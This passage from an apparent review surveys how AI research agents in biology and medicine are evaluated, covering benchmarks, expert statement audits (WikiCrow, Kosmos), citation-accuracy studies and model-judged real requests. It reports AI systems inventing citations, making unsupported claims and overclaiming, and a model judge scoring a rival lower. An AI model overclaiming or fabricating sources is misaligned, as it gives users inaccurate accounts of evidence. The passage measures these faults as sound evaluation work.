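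The open score is also imperfect, because an answer of 161 instead of 166 could reflect either a mistake or a defensible choice that the question leaves open. In one BixBench task, the agent must count how many microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, differ between patients and healthy people before a statistical correction. The count depends on how the analyst handles missing values and which version of a t-test they use. Deep Research usually failed this question but consistently answered two others on the same data that specified the method more fully.

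Another task, shown in the last row of the table, requires an average over "all 5 trees" but includes more than five files of evolutionary trees and doesn't indicate which to use. Weidener and colleagues report that Deep Research found the expected answer consistently in repeated runs, but it did not find it in the published run. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can do a particular analysis.

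### Two formats from the same findings

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) contains 50 open and 50 multiple-choice questions based on the same pool of 41 findings from single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. Language models extracted candidate findings from recent papers. Human reviewers then ran the papers' code and kept the findings they could reproduce.

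GPT-4o graded the open answers from 1 to 5 by breaking each one into separate facts and comparing them with the reference answer. The table shows the results for one agent, Biomni, with each of seven language models doing the planning.

| Model | Open questions (1 to 5) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.58 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.85 | 46% |
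| GPT-4o | 1.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.57 | 42% |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.53 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.47 | 40% |

The Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on multiple choice and on open questions is about 0.6. Claude Sonnet 4 is clearly best on the open questions, but on multiple choice four other models beat it or come within four points of it. GPT-4o is last on multiple choice and fourth on open questions.

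Part of the disagreement comes from how the answers were marked. Some multiple-choice questions have several correct options. GPT-4o selected 59% of the correct options on average, but more than half of the options it selected were wrong, and its overall accuracy was 18%. GPT-4o also graded its own open answers, which may have raised its place in that ranking. The researchers checked the grading with two other model judges, but only for the top three models, which all the judges ranked in the same order.

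A comparison of three agents used even fewer questions, because some of the agents couldn't handle large datasets. Biomni scored 50% on multiple choice and BixBench-Agent scored 44%, a difference of one question out of 18. On open questions, Biomni scored 2.31 and BixBench-Agent scored 2.34. The change in order is therefore weak evidence that the formats really differ.

HeurekaBench's open and multiple-choice sets also use different questions. Two questions about the same finding can differ in difficulty, so the benchmark can't measure how many points the options add. GPT-4o's grading of the open answers seems fairly sound. Eleven experts rated 25 of these answers, and GPT-4o's scores were within one point of their typical rating for at least 23, with a rank correlation of 0.90 or more. But the best and worst models in the table are only slightly more than one point apart, so single grades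 are less reliable than averages.

### Grading the files an agent produces

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on the data files they produce instead of a final answer. It asks them to repeat the analyses in 20 published studies from the raw data. Agents had up to 24 hours and were asked for 138 files in total, such as tables of gene activity. The researchers restricted web access to stop agents from finding the published results, and a language model reviewed requests for other pages.

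A program compares each file with the corresponding file from the original study. For a table of gene activity, it might multiply three scores between 0 and 1: one for including the right genes, one for including the right samples and one for how closely the numbers agree. Scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 0.90 give 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. If the third score were 0.82, the result would be 0.78 and the file would fail.

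An agent's score for a study is the share of its files that pass. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average across the 20 studies, at 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47. Guessing would score almost nothing, because an agent can't match thousands of values by luck. Models averaged 0.10 on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, compared with 0.37 on those with less than 50.

The pass threshold may be too strict. Experts rated 25 files from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the main biological meaning of the originals. Files rated 4 or 5 scored 0.80 on average, so the researchers made that the threshold. But some files in a group normally score below its average, so the program probably fails some files that experts would accept. It may also pass some that they would reject, and 25 files are too few to estimate well how often either error happens.

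Claude Opus 5 did well on most studies but saved some files in the wrong format for three of them, which lowered its average score to 0.41. A scientist might fix such a file in minutes or not notice the problem until a later analysis failed.

Koch and colleagues had to specify the methods in detail to make the files comparable, because an agent that chose a different but valid method could produce a very different table. BixBench3 therefore tests whether agents can carry out a planned analysis, but not whether they can choose a good one. It also treats the published files as correct, so an agent that avoided a mistake in the original study could lose marks.

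## Expert checks of what agents write

Research agents mostly write reports, which a program cannot check against a stored answer. Evaluators can instead run a statement audit, in which experts check individual statements sampled from a system's reports. The system sees no answer options and is very unlikely to produce a specific, correctly cited sentence by guessing.

### How a statement audit works

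WikiCrow, a system built on PaperQA2, writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. Its article on the gene FAM83H links mutations to a disorder that leaves tooth enamel soft and thin, and cites two papers. An audit of such articles has five steps:

1. Sample articles at random, then sample passages from them, so that nobody can pick the good ones.
2. Split the text into statements that an expert can check separately.
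3. Remove signs of who wrote each statement and mix in statements from a human-written text.
4. Ask experts to judge each statement.
5. Calculate the share that fails, with a margin of error.

The fourth step involves judging separately whether a statement is true and whether its citation is good, because either can be the case without the other.

| | The cited source supports it | The cited source doesn't support it |
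|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | True but poorly cited |
| False | The source is wrong or out of date | False and unsupported |

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of statements checked. If experts reject 26 of 190 statements (13.7%), the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.137 × 0.863/190) = 0.025. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 8.8% to 18.6%. Halving its width would take four times as many statements.

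This formula assumes that the statements are independent, but statements from the same report often aren't, because one misread paper can make several of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements from each report and ρ is the correlation between statements in the same report. If the 190 statements came from five reports and ρ were only 0.05, they would count as about 67 independent statements, and the interval would widen to 5–22%.

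### WikiCrow and Wikipedia

Skarlinski and colleagues generated WikiCrow articles on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. They drew 500 statements from each source, matched by gene, then removed the formatting and renumbered the citations to hide where each one came from. They hired four researchers, who graded 375 of the statements for $10 to $20 each. The results below leave out 35 that the graders couldn't assess, for example because the source was inaccessible.

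| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements assessed | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Precision | 86.1% | 71.2% |

Precision here is the share of cited statements that their sources supported, which differs from precision on LitQA2. The 11.4-point gap in unsupported statements has a 95% interval of about 3 to 20 points, so WikiCrow was probably better, but by an uncertain amount.

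The graders were told to judge only whether the sources supported each statement, not whether it was true according to other sources, so "unsupported" doesn't mean false. The researchers therefore examined every unsupported statement themselves. Of these, 12 from WikiCrow and 26 from Wikipedia contradicted their sources, went beyond them or had no support in any of them. Another 10 from WikiCrow and 16 from Wikipedia were probably right, but the citation was missing from that spot or too broad. The last WikiCrow statement was true but trivial.

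By this count, about 7% of WikiCrow's statements had a serious problem, compared with 15% of Wikipedia's. Some of the statements counted as problems could still be true. The researchers had built WikiCrow themselves, and they don't describe any blinding for this second step.

Disagreement between the graders makes the exact rates less certain. Two or more graders checked the same 40 statements and disagreed on 22.5% of them. If each grader misjudged 13% of statements at random, two graders would disagree about that often, and they would each reject 13% of the statements even in a perfect article. But the researchers' own review suggests that most of the rejected statements did have a fault. Random mistakes would also affect both sources equally, making the gap between them look smaller than it is. The comparison with Wikipedia is therefore more trustworthy than the 13.5% figure.

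### What the audit adds to LitQA2, and what it leaves out

PaperQA2 chose from listed answers on LitQA2, but for WikiCrow it had to decide what to write and find a source for it. The audit is therefore better evidence than the LitQA2 score that the system's own sentences are reliable, and it also compares them with human-written text on the same subject.

However, an audit of this kind can't detect omissions. An article could leave out a gene's most important link to disease without lowering its score, and a system could raise its score by writing only safe, obvious sentences. WikiCrow's articles averaged 1,219 words and Wikipedia's 890, so WikiCrow didn't score higher by writing less, but its longer articles aren't necessarily more complete. The audit also gives every error the same weight, whether it concerns a minor detail or the cause of a disease.

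The choice of topics probably helped too. Only 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes had full Wikipedia articles, and these are probably the most studied. Each WikiCrow article followed the same outline, with sections on structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. The result may not hold for an obscure gene or a question that needs a different outline.

### Finding contradictions in the literature

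The same researchers used PaperQA2 to look for papers that contradict one another. Their system, ContraCrow, extracts claims from a paper, searches for conflicting evidence and rates each claim from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a contradiction. For example, a 2010 paper linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in bowel cancer to longer survival, but a 2011 paper linked them to shorter survival.

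ContraCrow flagged as contradicted 6.85% of the 3,180 claims it extracted from 93 randomly chosen biology papers, an average of 2.34 per paper. Five experts then reviewed 100 of the flagged claims, along with ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it cited. They agreed with 70% of those flags, which gives 1.64 confirmed contradictions per paper. Skarlinski and colleagues call this figure a lower bound.

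That is probably too confident, because experts who read an argument for a contradiction may accept it too readily. The researchers tested this by giving experts 30 claims and the relevant passages without ContraCrow's reasoning. On average, two experts agreed on 75.5% of the claims, but an expert agreed with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. The researchers suspect that ContraCrow was overconfident. In the first test, experts were also no more likely to confirm claims it had rated 9 or 10 than those it had rated 8.

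ContraCrow's false-alarm rate on an automatic test is another reason for caution. When the researchers turned LitQA2 questions into true and false statements, ContraCrow wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones as contradicted by the literature. At that rate, it would have flagged about 220 of the 3,180 real claims even if none were contradicted, and it actually flagged about 218. Either ContraCrow raises fewer false alarms on ordinary claims, or the experts accepted some findings that were wrong.

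### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos is a later system from Edison Scientific, whose staff include several of PaperQA2's developers. It takes a dataset and a research goal, runs data-analysis and literature-search agents for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe an audit of 102 statements they sampled at random from three reports they considered representative. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and the total.

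| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Evaluators checked data-analysis statements by trying to reproduce the result with their own code, and literature statements by searching for evidence themselves. They did not see Kosmos's code or follow its citations, so this audit tested whether statements were true, while the WikiCrow audit tested whether sources supported them. In one rejected statement, Kosmos had mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation appear very strong.

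Evaluators judged interpretations only by whether the conclusion followed from a summary of the results, which they were told to assume was correct. In one case, the proportion of certain fats in mouse brains was 0.310 in cold mice and 0.300 in warm ones, and Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation that might protect the brain. The evaluator doubted that such a small change mattered.

The interpretation score excludes mistakes in the underlying analysis. If an interpretation depended on one data-analysis result, and errors in the two were independent, both would be right about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495). This matters because readers are most likely to remember and act on the interpretations. But the sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

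The overall figure of 79.4% is also less precise than it seems. Its interval is 72–87% if the 102 statements are treated as independent, but it would be 67–92% if each report supplied 34 statements and those within a report had a correlation of 0.05. The evaluators knew that an AI system had written the reports, and they graded no human-written ones, so the audit doesn't show whether a scientist would have scored higher.

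Evaluators could first answer "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". The researchers reviewed every "unsure" answer and, if the statement was unclear or lacked information, clarified it and asked the evaluator for a definite verdict. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the underlying finding was right, but readers of the original report don't get the clarification. Suppose evaluators were initially unsure about ten statements and judged eight of them supported after clarification. Only 73 of the 102 original statements (72%) would have been both clear and correct. The paper doesn't report the actual number.

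Mitchener and colleagues describe the evaluators as independent scientists but don't name their employers or report their pay. Two of the paper's authors from Edison Scientific coordinated the evaluation. A project supervisor at the company is also among the authors credited with evaluating Kosmos's output, though that credit may refer to other parts of the study. This doesn't show that the verdicts were biased, but the evidence would be stronger if an outside group had chosen the reports, recruited the evaluators and handled unclear statements.

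### How often experts miss errors

Both audits treat the experts' verdicts as correct. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check statements from research reports that AI had written on questions the specialists proposed in their own fields. A quarter of the statements were hidden tests with known answers. Four-fifths of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect.

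The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the tests correctly. If any rejection of a planted error counted as correct, they must have missed between a quarter and a half of the errors, depending on how many true statements they recognised as true.

Real audits may therefore undercount errors. If the Kosmos evaluators had missed a third of the false statements and rejected no true ones, Kosmos's true accuracy would be about 69% instead of 79%. They may well have caught more, since they reproduced analyses themselves and planted errors may be unusually hard to spot.

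Specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. Because the tests had known answers, the rise shows that seeing the agents' reasoning helped the specialists. A system's reasoning can also persuade experts of something false, as may have happened with ContraCrow. Adding hidden tests to other audits would show how much to trust the graders.

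### Citations in medical and scientific answers

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. According to the paper, a list of sources is often evidence only that the sources exist, and it is not always reliable evidence of that.

Models without search have often invented sources. In tests of OpenScholar, a literature-search system, GPT-4o made up 78–90% of its citations, according to infoDOCKET's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026). Newer models still make mistakes. In one condition of *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, researchers could fully verify about 62% of GPT-5's citations to journal articles but only 36% of its citations to books.

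Web search largely stops models from inventing sources, but a real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They split seven models' answers to 800 medical questions into separate statements, then used a program to compare each statement with its sources, checking 58,000 statement-source pairs in all. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

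Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of the answers were. Auditors will therefore learn more by checking a few statements in each of many answers than by checking many statements in a few answers.

Wu's team could check so many pairs because a language model did the grading. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. But model judges may accept too many statements. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts and a model judge checked whether citations fully supported statements in AI-written reports. In 85% of their disagreements, the judge accepted the statement and the experts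 didn't. Some of the disagreement came from statements by one system, Elicit, that the experts found confusing. Without these, the judge and the experts agreed on 75% of statements.

A program that checks only sentences with citations will also skip claims whose source appears earlier, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence (*DEER*, 2025). *DEER* traces such claims back to the earlier citation. Huang and colleagues add that a source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen.

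Experts can also compare whole answers. In *OpenScholar* (2024), they compared the system's answers with 108 written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small 8-billion-parameter model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, but preferred those from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time. The preprint concludes that OpenScholar's answers are more comprehensive, better organised and more useful, but these preferences don't show that the answers contained fewer errors.

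### Real requests without an answer key

Audits can also overstate how well a system works in use if the evaluators choose tasks that suit it. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *K-Bench* by using the opening messages from 178 real user sessions on K-Dense Web, a scientific agent that their company runs. In August 2026, they gave these messages to nine models word for word, with any attached files. About 70% of the requests included files, and many only partly specified the goal.

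Such requests have no reference answers, so three model judges scored the work from 0 to 10. The judges read a summary of each run and opened the files it had produced. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. No human scored any of the runs, so K-Bench scores only estimate whether scientists would accept the work.

The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order but disagreed about the scores. The table shows each judge's average scores for the two leading models.

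| Judge | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04, only because, when judging, it scored its closest rival much lower than the other two judges did. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, 22.2% of all runs would fully satisfy the user, compared with 48.9% according to Qwen3.8 Max. Without expert verdicts, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

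All nine models scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22, although the judges' scores also differed most on accuracy. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges recorded in 31.4% of their assessments. The rate ranged from about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The experts who evaluated Kosmos also noticed that it tended to overclaim. A multiple-choice test can't detect this fault because the test fixes the wording of each answer.

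Nearly half of the runs (47.9%) ended without an output file, though some requests needed only a written reply. The sample also isn't fully representative. Brueckner and colleagues started with 200 sessions and dropped 22 that at least one model had refused, and the requests came from users of one product in a single week.

### Cost, sample size, repeatability and realism

| | LitQA2 | WikiCrow audit | Kosmos audit | K-Bench |
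|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | A program | Four experts | Experts | Three model judges |
| Sample | 248 questions | 375 statements | 102 statements | 178 requests, nine models |
| Cost of grading | Almost nothing | $10–20 per statement | Not published | About $0.21 per assessment |
| Repeating it | Easy, but answers have leaked | Requires experts again | Requires experts again | Outsiders can't, because the requests are private |
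| Task | Find one fact in one paper | Write an article to a fixed plan | Analyse data and write a report | Do what a user asked |

Expert time is the main limit on audits. Huang and colleagues note that checking a single difficult claim can take hours and that one report may contain hundreds of claims. Whole answers can be quicker to check. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took 10 minutes to an hour per review.

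Because expert grading is expensive, samples are small and can reveal only large differences in accuracy. An audit would need about 640 independent statements from each of two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting that one is 85% accurate and the other 79%. Grading them would cost $13,000 to $26,000 at WikiCrow's rates, and the developer would have to pay again after every major change to the system. Rerunning LitQA2 costs only as much as generating the agent's answers, which was $1 to $3 per question for PaperQA2.

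K-Bench's 4,806 assessments cost $997 to judge, much less per assessment than an expert audit. Having experts grade a random sample of the same runs would show how far to trust the judges' scores. Even 100 runs, each graded by one expert, would be enough to tell whether the share of runs that would satisfy a scientist is closer to 22% or 49%.
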